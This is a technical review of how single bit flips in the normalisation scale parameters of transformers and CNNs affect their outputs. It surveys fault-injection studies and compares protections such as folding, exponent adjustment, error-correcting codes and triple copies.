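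Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer. The output normalisation limits each feature that a sublayer adds to the stream to √d times that feature's γ, however large an error inside the sublayer becomes. This limit might help to explain a result that Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) report in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*. They used five methods to pick weight bits in three language models, with each method picking 64 bits per model, and flipped the bits one at a time. A flip removed at least a tenth of the model's accuracy in 123 of 320 cases for Mistral-7B and 85 for Llama-2-7B, but in only 5 for Gemma-2-2B. Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemma is less sensitive because it has fewer extreme feature values. They tested neither explanation. The extra normalisation layers would not protect against a fault in their own γ.

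The final normalisation layer is a special case. It has no residual connection around it and no normalisation layer after it. Its output goes straight to the output matrix U, which gives each word v in the vocabulary a score:

score of v = Σⱼ γⱼx̂ⱼUⱼᵥ

If one γᵢ becomes huge but finite, the term γᵢx̂ᵢUᵢᵥ outweighs the others. The word with the largest Uᵢᵥ then scores highest when x̂ᵢ is positive, and the word with the smallest scores highest when x̂ᵢ is negative. Unless the scores overflow, the model can produce only these two words, whatever the input. (Wang and colleagues saw a similar symptom after flips in ordinary weights. In Llama-2-7B, 25 of the 64 flips selected with one method made at least 90% of the answers begin with the same token.) If γᵢ instead drops to nearly zero, the scores lose one of their d terms, which should rarely matter.

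Experiments offer some indirect support for treating the end of the network separately. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* reports how often a corrupted result in each part of six language models led to a wrong final output. The proportion was highest for the output matrix, at over 0.18 in the smallest Qwen3 model. It was about 0.03 to 0.06 for attention and the MLP, and generally below 0.02 for normalisation. The normalisation figure pools all the normalisation layers, and only one of GPT-2's 25 is the final one, so it provides little information about that layer.

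### LLMFI and faults in computed values

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) ran a much broader experiment with the fault injection program LLMFI. They tested three main language models, Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek LLM 7B and Gemma 7B, on thirteen tasks covering reasoning, languages other than English, mathematics and programming. Each trial flipped a single bit, either in a value the model had just computed or in a stored weight. The models ran in FP16 except in experiments on other number formats.

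Averaged over random locations and the three models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 on tasks where the model writes out an answer. To compare the parts of a block, Huang and colleagues injected faults into the last block while the model produced the first token of its answer to yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. The MLP's down-projection was the most error-prone part in all three models.

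| Model | BoolQ accuracy without faults | With faults in the last down-projection |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 84.00% | 76.78% |
| DeepSeek | 82.13% | 72.13% |
| Gemma | 85.01% | 74.58% |

Layer normalisation was moderately resilient, as were the matrices that compute attention's queries, keys and values. The matrices that expand the vector at the start of the MLP were the most resilient.

Huang and colleagues attribute this order to dimension: expanding a vector spreads an error out, and compressing it concentrates the error. Direct access to the residual stream explains their results and those of Xie and colleagues together better than dimension does. An error in the down-projection's output enters the stream directly, whereas an error in the expanding matrices passes through more steps first. SiLU removes some of the very large negative values, and the down-projection's small weights shrink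 what is left. Xie and colleagues found that the matrix producing attention's output, which also writes directly to the stream, was highly sensitive too, although it leaves the dimension unchanged.

The result for layer normalisation concerns faults in the layer's computed output, not in its stored γ. A fault in the output changes one feature of one token, whereas a fault in γ changes that feature for every token until the software reloads the correct value. In this test, the model was processing only one token when the fault struck, so the difference was smaller than usual. But the affected values also differ, because a normalisation layer's outputs lie on both sides of zero, while its γ values may all lie between 1 and 2, where flipping the top exponent bit gives NaN.

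Even reloading γ may not undo the damage. As a language model reads a prompt, it saves each token's attention keys and values in the KV cache and reuses them for every word it writes. If the γ before attention is faulty at that point, the cached keys and values are wrong and stay wrong until the model reads the prompt again. Huang and colleagues found that flipping a single bit in the KV cache lowered accuracy by only 0.23 to 0.78 points on ARC, a set of school science questions. A huge γ would be a much larger fault because it would corrupt nearly all the keys and values in its block.

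Huang and colleagues also flipped bits in stored weights, but pooled the results across parts of the block. Flips during prompt processing reduced average ARC accuracy from 76.31% to 74.93%, a loss of 1.8% of the correct answers. Two of the six active parts in a Phi block are normalisation layers. If LLMFI chose all six equally often, a third of the flips hit a γ, and one in sixteen of those, or 2.1% of all trials, hit its top exponent bit. Flips of that bit could therefore account for anywhere from none to all of the loss.

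#### Which bits and formats did most harm

Flipping bit 14, the top exponent bit in FP16, lowered accuracy far more than flipping the other bits. When Huang and colleagues flipped it in values that Phi computed while processing the prompt, BoolQ accuracy fell from 84.00% to 62.79%. A model that always answered yes would score about the same, since yes is the correct answer to roughly 62% of BoolQ's questions. The match may be a coincidence, because the 62.79% is an average over many different flips. Flips at the other positions gave between 80.46% and 92.89%. The highest of these is almost nine points above the fault-free accuracy, which is strange and suggests that the test used fewer questions than the main experiment or was otherwise noisy.

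The researchers ranked number formats by how well the models recovered from a flip. Quantised integers were the most resilient, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. They attribute BF16's last place to its large exponent field, but FP32's is the same size. BF16 more likely ranked below FP32 because each trial flipped one random bit, which is the top exponent bit in one trial out of 16 for BF16 but only one out of 32 for FP32. If faults strike every stored bit at the same rate, FP32's advantage largely disappears, because each number has one top exponent bit in either format.

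The ranking comes from faults in computed values, so it may not apply to γ. A γ that is still in BF16 also does not benefit from the resilience of integers.

Mixture-of-experts models split the MLP into many alternatives (the experts) and use only a few for each token. Flips in stored weights lowered the ARC score of a mixture-of-experts version of Phi by 0.66 points, compared with 1.38 for the ordinary version. Huang and colleagues explain that many flips hit experts that the model was not using. But the normalisation layers before the experts process every token, so a faulty γ there is used every time.

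### Parameters that the experiments left out

Several well-known studies of transformers report no danger from γ, mainly because they did not test it. The earliest concern vision transformers. In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) flipped bits in the results of multiplications and additions in four 8-bit image classifiers. They scored each part of a network by how much accuracy returned when they shielded that part from faults. The MLP scored as the most fragile, but this measure tends to give higher scores to parts that perform many operations. Normalisation performs few, so it could score low even if each fault there did great harm. The study did not flip bits in stored parameters such as γ.

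*Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* flipped stored bits. Its comparison of the parts of a block covered the 8-bit weights of four matrices, two in attention and two in the MLP, and it gives no separate result for LayerNorm. The first block was especially sensitive, as were the MLPs in the middle and later blocks. Removing whole blocks instead of damaging them lowered accuracy in a similar pattern, so the ranking probably reflects how much the network relies on each block.

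Two other vision-transformer studies came closer, but *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* left bit 30 out of its tests, and Ahmadilivani and colleagues pooled the normalisation parameters with the model's other parameters.

Studies of language models have the same gap. *GoldenTransformer* (2025) describes single bit flips in the first ten blocks of GPT-2, tested with 30 random seeds. GPT-2 appeared resilient, but the researchers flipped only mantissa bits, which cannot turn a γ into NaN or a huge number. Wang and colleagues converted each weight array to 8-bit integers before flipping a bit in it, which rules out the same two outcomes. At least two of their five selection methods also searched only the attention and MLP matrices.

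*Forget and Rewire*, a method for making transformers more resistant to bit flips, works on their linear layers (the large weight matrices). *Rotated Robustness* does too, and states that its experiments leave out normalisation parameters. Its linear-layer results still suggest which γ might matter most. A flip that changes a weight by ΔW changes the layer's output by xΔW, where x is the weight's input. In OPT-125M, one input feature reached about 6 while its neighbours stayed within roughly ±0.2, and flipping a single bit in a weight attached to that feature raised perplexity from 25 to about 2,480. Similarly, an error Δγ changes a normalisation layer's output by x̂Δγ, where x̂ is the normalised feature that γ scales. For moderate errors, the γ of an unusually large feature should therefore be more sensitive than the rest.

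The method in *Rotated Robustness* mixes the features with a rotation matrix Q before they enter the linear layer and builds the reverse rotation into the weights, so that no single feature is unusually large. A rotation does not change the length of a vector, so RMSNorm's division would still work on rotated features. The multiplication by γ would not, because in general

diag(γ)Q ≠ Q diag(γ)

where diag(γ) is the matrix with the γ on its diagonal. Scaling each feature and then rotating gives a different vector from rotating first and then scaling. Applying the same rotation to a normalisation layer would therefore change what the layer computes, and the researchers conclude that γ needs a separate form of protection.

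Flipping bits chosen at random from a whole model rarely tests the normalisation parameters. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 blocks and 2,048 features, so its 33 normalisation layers hold 67,584 of its 1.23 billion parameters, or one in about 18,000. With 16-bit storage, a random flip would hit the top exponent bit of a γ about once in 290,000 attempts. Averages can also hide rare failures. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of random parameter faults, found that a language model can look resilient when judged by accuracy but not when its output is read closely.

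The closest experiment to a direct test is Abumandour's on GPT-2, in which 20 random flips in the high-precision parameters produced meaningless text in 32 of 50 trials. If these parameters were the model's biases, γ and β in 32-bit floating point, there were about 121,000 of them, including 19,200 γ. The chance that at least one of 20 flips hit the top exponent bit of a γ would then be about 9%, enough to explain only around five of the 32 failures. Most of the others must have come from flips in biases, β or other bits of γ. Testing γ alone would take only 19,200 runs, each flipping the top exponent bit of one γ in GPT-2.

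## Storing the same network in values that survive a flip better

Many different sets of stored numbers make a network compute exactly the same outputs. For example, doubling both a number and its divisor changes nothing, but the effect of a bit flip can depend heavily on which pair is stored. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues propose several protections for the U-Net that make use of this, and none needs extra memory or computation once the network is running. They measured two of them. Folding removes the normalisation parameters altogether, and exponent adjustment shifts some parameters slightly, out of the ranges where one flip does the most harm.

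### Folding batch normalisation into the convolution

For one channel, a convolution followed by batch normalisation computes

y = γ(Σwx + b − μ)/s + β, with s = √(σ² + ε)

where w and b are the convolution's weights and bias. At inference everything here except x is constant, so multiplying out the bracket gives an ordinary convolution:

y = Σŵx + b̂, with ŵ = γw/s and b̂ = γ(b − μ)/s + β

The software stores ŵ and b̂ and discards γ, β and both running statistics, which leaves about 24,000 fewer numbers in the U-Net. Folding also removes the stored variance, where a flipped sign bit can produce NaN, although the fault injection did not test this.

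Folding removed the parameter sets with the highest error rates from both the unpruned and the pruned network. Error rates also fell in the convolution weights but stayed the same in the transposed convolutions, which enlarge the image in the decoder and have no normalisation layer after them.

The improvement in the weights is odd, and the paper gives no reason for it. Flipping bit 30 in a weight below 1 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. Without folding, the normalisation layer then multiplies the result by γ/s. With folding, ŵ already includes that factor, so the channel ends up with the same enormous number as long as ŵ is also below 1. Lower exponent bits can behave differently because w and ŵ have different exponents, but flipping them caused far fewer errors to begin with.

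The biases got worse, and an example makes the reason clear. If b = 0.1, μ = 0.5, s = 0.4, γ = 1.3 and β = 0.2, then b̂ = 1.3 × (−0.4)/0.4 + 0.2 = −1.1. A small negative bias is fairly safe because a ReLU follows, but at −1.1 a flip of bit 30 gives NaN. By contrast, a weight of 0.02 only grows to 0.065.

The researchers counted the biases in five sensitive layers of the unpruned network. Before folding, all 448 lay between −1 and 1.

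| Convolution | Biases | Magnitude 1 to 2 after folding | Magnitude above 2 after folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 32 | 8 | 9 |
| 4th | 64 | 1 | 0 |
| 7th | 256 | 19 | 7 |
| 20th | 64 | 33 | 3 |
| 22nd | 32 | 2 | 4 |

The layers with the most biases in the risky ranges also had the highest error rates. Biases above 2 are less vulnerable to flips in bit 30 but more vulnerable to flips in the lower exponent bits. In the pruned network, flips in bits 24 to 29 caused many errors, whereas before pruning they had caused few or none.

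Folding still seems worthwhile, because a flip of bit 30 was dangerous in almost every γ, whereas many folded biases remain small and negative. Most software already folds for speed, including the software that produced the 8-bit U-Net, where the biases were the vulnerable part.

### Why LayerNorm and RMSNorm fold only partway

Folding requires μ and s to be constants. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* that LayerNorm has to normalise each input separately. RMSNorm also computes its divisor for each input, so fixed weights cannot do the division in advance for either method.

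The scale parameters can still move, but forwards, into the linear layer that reads the normalised vector:

output k = Σⱼ (γⱼx̂ⱼ)Wⱼₖ = Σⱼ x̂ⱼ(γⱼWⱼₖ)

The software stores γⱼWⱼₖ instead of Wⱼₖ and skips the multiplication by γ. *Reducing Fine-Tuning Memory Overhead by Approximate and Memory-Sharing Backpropagation* (2024) shows this merger for RMSNorm. The software can also merge a LayerNorm's β into the linear layer by adding Σⱼ βⱼWⱼₖ to that layer's bias.

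*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) converts LayerNorm models into RMSNorm models with identical outputs. It multiplies γ into the next matrix and builds the mean subtraction into the previous one, so that only the division remains. This allows it to rotate the features, which a separate γ would interfere with, as it did in *Rotated Robustness*. Absorbing γ also means there is no separate γ to protect.

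Absorbing γ should clearly make the network less vulnerable to bit flips. A γ of 1.3 scales one feature of every token, and a single flip can make it NaN. Once absorbed, γ remains only as a factor in thousands of weights, each perhaps 0.026 and each feeding a single output feature. Flipping the top exponent bit of such a weight is still ruinous in FP32 or BF16, but these weights were just as fragile before γ was absorbed. This conclusion comes from arithmetic, and Ashkboos and colleagues did not test it because their aim was to make models smaller.

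Moving γ forwards into the next linear layer can take extra memory, and sometimes it isn't possible. The final normalisation layer's γ would move into the output matrix, but models such as GPT-2 also use that matrix to look up input tokens, so the software would need a second copy. When normalisation comes after a sublayer, the scaled vector goes straight into the residual stream, with no linear layer in between to absorb γ.

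Two papers remove more of the layer, but they change the network instead of storing it differently. *Pangu Light* (2025) replaces the RMSNorm after each sublayer with a fixed average scale, which folds into the preceding matrix much as batch normalisation does. This is an approximation, because the divisor no longer depends on the input. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes fine-tuning four sizes of GPT-2 until they worked without LayerNorm. A small gap in loss remained even after longer fine-tuning. Both approaches also remove the limit that normalisation places on finite errors.

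### Rescaling γ against the stored variance

Sometimes a batch normalisation layer has to stay separate, for instance because a ReLU sits between it and the convolution. Its stored numbers still have some slack. For any positive c,

γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) = cγ(x − μ)/√(c²(σ² + ε))

The network can therefore store cγ instead of γ, and c²(σ² + ε) − ε instead of the variance, which gives the right divisor once the software adds ε. If c is a power of two, cγ needs no rounding. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues suggest adjusting the normalisation parameters in this general way but report no measurements of it, so what follows is worked out from the number format.

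Take γ = 1.3 in FP32. The table shows what a flip does to the stored number.

| Stored as | Bit 30 | Bit 29 | Bit 28 | Bit 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (c = 1/2) | 2.2 × 10³⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0025 |
| 1.3 (c = 1) | NaN | 7.0 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0051 |
| 2.6 (c = 2) | 3.5 × 10⁻³⁹ | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 666 |

Halving γ removes the initial NaN, but the faulty channel can still overflow. The layer now divides by a number half as large, so the channel's effective scale is 4.4 × 10³⁸, which is more than FP32 can hold. The output overflows to infinity wherever the normalised input exceeds about 0.77, and NaN returns once later layers add infinities of opposite signs. A smaller c would not help, because the flip makes the channel 2¹²⁸ times too large whatever the value of c.

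Halving makes more sense in a network with bounded activation functions, which cap infinity but typically let NaN through. (Storing γ as its distance from 1, so that 1.3 becomes 0.3, also takes it out of the NaN range, at the cost of an addition.)

Doubling γ to 2.6 has the opposite effect. A flip of bit 30 now nearly silences the channel, but the lower exponent bits have changed from ones to zeros, so flipping any of them makes γ larger. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives the general rule that flipping exponent bit j, counted from zero, multiplies or divides a number by 2 to the power 2ʲ. Flipping bit 29 (j = 6) therefore multiplies γ by 2⁶⁴, and flipping any of bits 26 to 28 multiplies it by at least 256. Doubling γ thus leaves four dangerous bits in place of one ruinous one. The pruned U-Net's seventh normalisation layer, where some γ exceed 2, had this pattern of errors.

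The trade is better in FP16, whose exponent has only five bits. A γ stored as 2.6 falls to almost zero if bit 14 flips, and any other single flip multiplies it by at most 256. If the same γ were stored as 0.65, one flip could multiply it by 65,536.

#### When bit 30 is already safe

The best magnitude for stored values is different if something else protects bit 30. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, assumed such protection. They multiplied each layer's weights by a constant before storing them and divided by the same constant after reading them back. At a bit error rate of 10⁻³, ResNet18 in FP32 kept 53.3% accuracy when they scaled the largest weight of each layer to 1.9999, and 14.8% when they scaled it to 1. Accuracy fell sharply when they scaled it above 2.

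If bit 30, the top exponent bit, stays 0, a stored number stays below 2 even if its other bits flip. If each layer's weights are also scaled so that the largest is just under 2, a fault can't make any weight noticeably larger than that. The range from 1 to 2 is therefore the worst for an unprotected γ, but one of the best for a γ whose top exponent bit is protected.

Fuengfusin and Tamukoh's method requires one division per weight. They also tried postponing the division to the network's final scores, which lowered AlexNet's fault-free accuracy from 56.55% to 54.13%. Batch normalisation already divides by the standard deviation, so rescaling γ requires no extra division.

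#### What happens to the variance

The variance has its own ranges in which a bit flip is dangerous. Multiplying γ by c multiplies the variance by c², so the variance moves twice as far as γ on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how flipping bit 30 of the stored variance affects a channel when ε = 10⁻⁵.

| Original variance | c = 1/2 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | silenced | silenced | silenced |
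| 0.3 | silenced | silenced | NaN |
| 0.5 | silenced | silenced | amplified 447 times |
| 1.3 | silenced | NaN | amplified 721 times |
| 5 | NaN | amplified 707 times | amplified 1,414 times |

Doubling γ thus makes some harmless variances dangerous. Halving it mostly helps, but moves variances between 4 and 8 into the NaN range. The layer can use a different c for each channel, so channels with those variances could use c = 1/4 to avoid that range.

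Flipping other exponent bits can shrink the variance to almost nothing. This amplifies a channel by at most c√((σ² + ε)/ε), so halving γ halves the worst case. Flipping the sign bit still gives NaN for any c, unless the stored variance is smaller than ε. In the U-Net the variances are usually well below 1, so a c of 1/2 should do them little harm.

#### Other ways to move a value

Adding δ to the running mean μ and γδ/s to β also leaves the output unchanged. For example, if γ/s is 2, lowering μ by 0.2 means β can be lowered from 1.2 to 0.8, which is outside the range where a single bit flip can produce NaN.

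Scale can also be moved between layers. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019) uses the fact that multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A channel can therefore be scaled down in one layer if the next layer's weights are scaled up to compensate. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues propose this for convolution weights, and it would work equally well for γ and β together. It fails with sigmoid, which lacks this scaling property. RMSNorm has no stored variance to compensate for a change in γ, but when a linear layer follows directly, that layer's weights can do so.

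The researchers also suggest setting unimportant parameters between 1 and 2 to zero, so that flipping bit 30 gives 2 instead of NaN.

### Adjusting the exponent by one

Rescaling leaves the network's function exactly the same but requires a second number to compensate for the change. The method that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tested most fully changes individual parameters and introduces a small error.

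The tool looks for exponents that one bit flip would turn into either all ones, which gives infinity or NaN, or a zero followed by seven ones, which gives a number between 1 and 2. It raises or lowers each such exponent by one, then sets the mantissa to its minimum or maximum, whichever brings the number closer to its original value.

A γ of 1.005, for example, has the exponent field 01111111 and would become NaN if the top exponent bit flipped. The tool lowers the field to 01111110 and raises the mantissa to its maximum, which gives 0.99999994. A bias of 0.1249 has the field 01111011, so flipping bit 25 would raise it to 1.998. The tool replaces it with 0.125, which has the field 01111100, so no flip in the lower seven exponent bits can raise it above 0.5.

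This works only for numbers close to a power of two. A γ of 1.3 doesn't qualify, because lowering its exponent would take it to just under 1. The tool's four settings determine how close a number must be, and the table gives their effect on the unpruned, unfolded network when no bits flip. (Weighted overlap gives rare classes more influence.)

| Setting | Mantissa must be below or above | Parameters changed | Global overlap | Weighted overlap |
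|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 94.71% | 88.54% |
| 1 | 1.001 or 1.999 | 2,433 | 94.71% | 88.54% |
| 2 | 1.01 or 1.99 | 5,993 | 94.72% | 88.56% |
| 3 | 1.05 or 1.95 | 21,544 | 8.76% | 25.23% |
| 4 | 1.1 or 1.9 | 40,754 | 14.20% | 6.38% |

Setting 3 ruined the network, although it changed fewer than one parameter in a thousand and none by more than about 5%. The folded version of the same network kept a global overlap of 94.47% with 36,534 parameters changed, so the normalisation parameters probably caused the collapse. Every γ between 1 and 1.05 moves down. Each layer's output may then drift in the same direction, away from the fixed mean and variance that the next layer uses, and the mismatch could build up over 22 layers. This explanation is a guess, and the collapse isn't inevitable, since the pruned network lost little under setting 4.

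#### Results with bit flips

To test the protection, the researchers flipped only the risky bit in the parameters the tool had selected. The error rates therefore apply to those few thousand parameters, not the whole network. The error rates for bit 30 were as follows:

| Version | Setting | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, not folded | 2 | 7.76% | 0.72% |
| Pruned, not folded | 4 | 100% | 79.50% |
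| Unpruned, folded | 2 | 88.91% | 65.23% |
| Pruned, folded | 3 | 100% | 72.09% |

The best result came from the version that these flips had harmed least to begin with. Some of its γ values very close to 1 are in the base of the U-Net, where huge numbers die out but NaN does not. In the other three versions, most flips remained ruinous, as expected from the arithmetic of halving γ. Flipping bit 30 of 0.99999994 gives 3.4 × 10³⁸, the largest number FP32 can hold. This is better than NaN only if a later operation removes it, such as a ReLU after a negative bias.

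At the lower exponent bits of the unpruned, unfolded network, protection reduced the error rate everywhere except at bit 25, where it rose from 5.54% to 10.01%. The researchers suggest that the adjusted network already labels many pixels differently before any flip, which would count as errors. This can't be right for bit 25. Such a difference would raise the error rate at every bit, and at bits 28 and 29 the protected network's rate was only 0.04%. (The explanation does fit the pruned, unfolded network at setting 4, where the rate at both of those bits went from zero to 1.61%.)

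A gap in the tool's arithmetic may partly explain the result at bit 25. When the tool lowers an exponent, the risky lower bit usually stays 0. For example, flipping bit 25 turns 0.063 into 1.008. After adjustment, the value is just under 0.0625, and the same flip raises it to just under 1. The exponent is no longer full, but the jump is practically the same size. Raising the exponent, as the tool did for the bias of 0.1249, does remove the danger because the risky bit becomes 1, and flipping it makes the number smaller. This explains why the adjustment didn't help at bit 25, but not why the error rate nearly doubled. The overlap with the true labels hardly changed there (83.04% before and 83.11% after).

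## Error-correcting codes, copies and range checks

Folding and re-encoding can make a flip less harmful, but they leave the wrong number in memory. Hardware or software can also repair the number, or detect the error before the network uses it. Both require extra information about the correct value, anything from a full copy to the range it should fall in.

### Correcting one error and detecting two

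The usual protection for memory is a SECDED code (single-error correction, double-error detection). It adds check bits to each word of memory, typically 8 for every 64 data bits, an overhead of 12.5%. Each check bit records whether a certain subset of the data bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. When a program reads the word, the memory controller repeats the checks, and the combination of failed checks locates a single-bit error.

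A toy version with four data bits and four checks, A to D, works like this:

| Data bit | Checks that include it |
|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, D |
| 2 | A, C, D |
| 3 | A, B, D |
| 4 | A, B, C |

If bit 1 flips, checks B, C and D fail. No other single flip causes that combination, so the controller inverts bit 1. If bits 1 and 2 both flip, their effects cancel in C and D, and only A and B fail. An even number of failed checks means two errors. The controller can report the fault but can't repair it, because flips in the check bits of A and B would make the same two checks fail.

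Three flips are worse. If bits 1, 2 and 3 flip, only check D fails. The controller treats this as an error in D's check bit, flips that bit and passes on three wrong data bits without warning.

Mubarik and colleagues explain that in the full-size code, every data bit again has its own combination of an odd number of checks. With r check bits there are 2^(r−1) odd combinations, and the check bits use r of them. Seven check bits would leave 57 combinations for 64 data bits, so the code needs eight, which leave 120. The data and check bits together use 72 of the 128 odd combinations, so slightly more than half of all triple errors should look like a single error and lead to a false repair.

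One particle can flip several neighbouring cells. Mubarik and colleagues recommend interleaving, which stores the bits of two words alternately, so that a strike on two adjacent cells leaves one correctable error in each word. In their comparison, this approach took 56% of the circuit area of a code that can correct two errors in the same word.

NVIDIA's documentation lists single-bit correction for the main memory of its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors. After an error that the code can't correct, these processors can stop using the affected page or switch to a spare row. According to NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, some on-chip memories have SECDED and others have only parity, a single check that detects an odd number of flips but can't locate them. Protection varies more among embedded devices. Parts sold for cars and aircraft often have error correction, but many cheaper boards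 don't, so a designer has to look it up for the exact part.

Protecting all of the memory does not correct faults in the rest of the chip. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, exposed graphics processors running object detectors and an image classifier to a neutron beam. On the older of two processors, turning on SECDED for the registers, shared memory and caches reduced silent output errors by 14 to 22%, but did not reduce the errors that changed a detection or a class. The researchers explain that the code repairs flips in memory, which usually corrupt one result or one line of results, while faults in scheduling and arithmetic bypass the code and can corrupt a whole block.

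(In one detector, the share of silent errors that changed a detection rose from 8% to 61% with the code on. Together with the small drop in silent errors, that would make such errors about six times as frequent. Error correction shouldn't cause this, and the paper does not explain it.)

The experiment concerned faults in the processor chip, but γ spends most of its time in main memory, so the result is weak evidence about stored parameters. It does show that a corrected γ can still pass through unprotected circuits before it is multiplied.

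### Three copies and a vote

A simpler method is to store three copies of each number and take a majority vote on every bit:

result = (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)

Suppose memory holds three copies of a γ whose top exponent bit is 0. If that bit flips in one copy, a majority vote still returns 0. The result is wrong only if the same bit flips in at least two copies, which has a probability of about 3p² when each bit flips independently with a small probability p. The copies should be far apart in memory so that one fault can't damage two of them.

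Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues reject triple copies for embedded networks because of the memory and time they take. That is a fair objection for a whole network, but normalisation parameters are a much smaller group. Llama-2-7B has 32 blocks with two RMSNorm layers each, plus a final one. Its 65 vectors of 4,096 values make 266,240 scale parameters, about 0.004% of the model's 6.74 billion parameters. With 16-bit storage, the extra memory is as follows:

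| Protection | For γ only | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| SECDED (8 check bits per 64) | 0.07 MB | 1,700 MB |
| Two extra copies | 1.1 MB | 27,000 MB |

The extra reading is also negligible. To generate one token for a single user, the model reads nearly all of its 13.5 GB of parameters, and two more copies of γ add less than 0.01% to that.

At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵, about 43 bits of this model's unprotected γ would flip. If γ were stored in three copies and read by majority vote, the chance of any wrong bit would be about one in 800.

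### How many failures γ could cause

Protecting γ is cheap because there are so few of these parameters, but for the same reason random flips rarely hit them. Let f be the share of stored bits that belong to γ, and let s be how many times as likely a flip in γ is to cause a failure as a flip elsewhere. The share of all failures that start in γ is then

share = fs / (fs + 1 − f)

In Llama-2-7B with 16-bit storage throughout, f is 0.0000395.

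| Sensitivity of γ relative to the other parameters | Share of failures that start in γ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% |
| 10 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 25,300 | 50% |

γ would have to be roughly 25,000 times as sensitive as the average of the other parameters to cause half of all failures. That is hard to imagine in a 16-bit model. Suppose only 1% of flips in the other parameters caused a failure. Even if every single flip in γ did, down to the lowest mantissa bit, s would be 100 and γ would cause 0.4% of failures.

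Keeping three copies of γ alone therefore barely changes such a model's overall failure rate under random faults. The ordinary weights need protection first, and a code that covers the whole memory also covers γ. Separate protection for γ is easier to justify in quantised models, where flips in the weights do less harm and γ takes up a larger share of the bits. If the other parameters of Llama-2-7B shrink to 4 bits, the break-even sensitivity falls from 25,300 to about 6,300, ignoring the quantisation step sizes, which take up more bits than γ. Separate protection is also easier to justify when a safety case depends on the worst single flip, because γ's share of the bits then doesn't matter.

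Unlike random faults, deliberate ones hit bits that an attacker has chosen. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite a result in which flipping 13 chosen bits, out of 93 million weight bits, made an 8-bit ResNet-18 malfunction. Comparable damage usually takes far more random flips. An attacker can target a group of parameters however few bits it occupies, so even a tiny group can matter a great deal. But guarding γ alone would not be enough against deliberate faults either. Hong and colleagues found that, in most of their image classifiers, over 40% of the parameters had a bit whose flip did serious damage, and nearly all of those parameters were ordinary weights.

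### How often flips happen

The absolute risk depends on the upset rate, which is easy to get wrong. Manufacturers give it in FIT ("failures in time"), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, for example, give a rate of five flips an hour for their unpruned 8-bit U-Net, but it should be five per million hours. At their assumed 20 FIT per megabit, the network's 249 megabits give about 5,000 FIT, or one flip in roughly 200,000 hours.

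The choice of failure rate also matters. Mubarik and colleagues use 1,000 FIT per megabit for SRAM at ground level. They correctly calculate that 8 MB of unprotected memory has a rate of 64,000 FIT, or one failure every 1.8 years. The older SRAM rate used by Yan and colleagues is equivalent to about 4,800 FIT per megabit.

| Upset rate (FIT per megabit) | Average time between flips in the 8-bit U-Net |
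|---|---|
| 20 | 23 years |
| 1,000 | 5.5 months |
| 4,800 | 5 weeks |

These rates differ by a factor of 240 and apply to different chips, so a designer needs the rate for the specific device at its operating altitude. None applies directly to a large language model, whose weights are mostly in DRAM.

At an illustrative rate of 1,000 FIT per megabit, the γ parameters of one unprotected copy of Llama-2-7B would suffer a bit flip about every 27 years. Across 10,000 such copies, there would be about one flip a day in γ and about 25,000 a day in the other parameters.

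### Protecting some bits more than others

Since most of the danger comes from flips in a few bits, several groups have tried to save memory or circuitry by protecting only those bits. Mubarik and colleagues protect the sign and exponent of each floating-point number with full SECDED and the upper mantissa bits with single-error correction, and leave the lowest bits unprotected. Their tests on 16 models suggest that the lowest 6 bits of FP16, 4 of BF16 and 15 of FP32 can safely go without protection.

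The code identifies errors in the upper mantissa bits by combinations with an even number of failed checks, which ordinary SECDED reserves for reporting double errors. This makes the encoding and decoding circuits 27.8% smaller, but two flips among the sign and exponent bits can look like one flip in the mantissa. The controller then changes a fairly harmless mantissa bit and leaves the exponent wrong. An additional check bit prevents this miscorrection.

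The design applies only to values the network computes, such as activations and running sums. Weights and other inputs keep full error correction, because a fault in a stored parameter affects every later use of it. Stored γ would therefore keep full error correction too, and the study provides no evidence that weaker protection would be enough for it.

#### Choosing which parameters to protect

Traiola, Kritikakou and Sentieys (2023), in *A machine-learning-guided framework for fault-tolerant DNNs*, choose which whole parameters to protect rather than which bit positions. They inject faults into a sample of parameters, train a classifier to predict which of the rest are critical, and add a single-error-correcting code only to the critical ones. This needed 61% less extra memory on average than protecting every parameter, and 79% less at best.

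The savings were much smaller in FP32, at 30% for LeNet-5 and 11% for ResNet-18, because a large share of the parameters have at least one dangerous bit and must be protected. In the fixed-point versions, most of the remaining overhead was the list that uses one bit per parameter to mark which are critical. Traiola and colleagues do not report normalisation parameters separately. Protecting γ as a group would need no such list, because the software already stores the location of each layer's γ.

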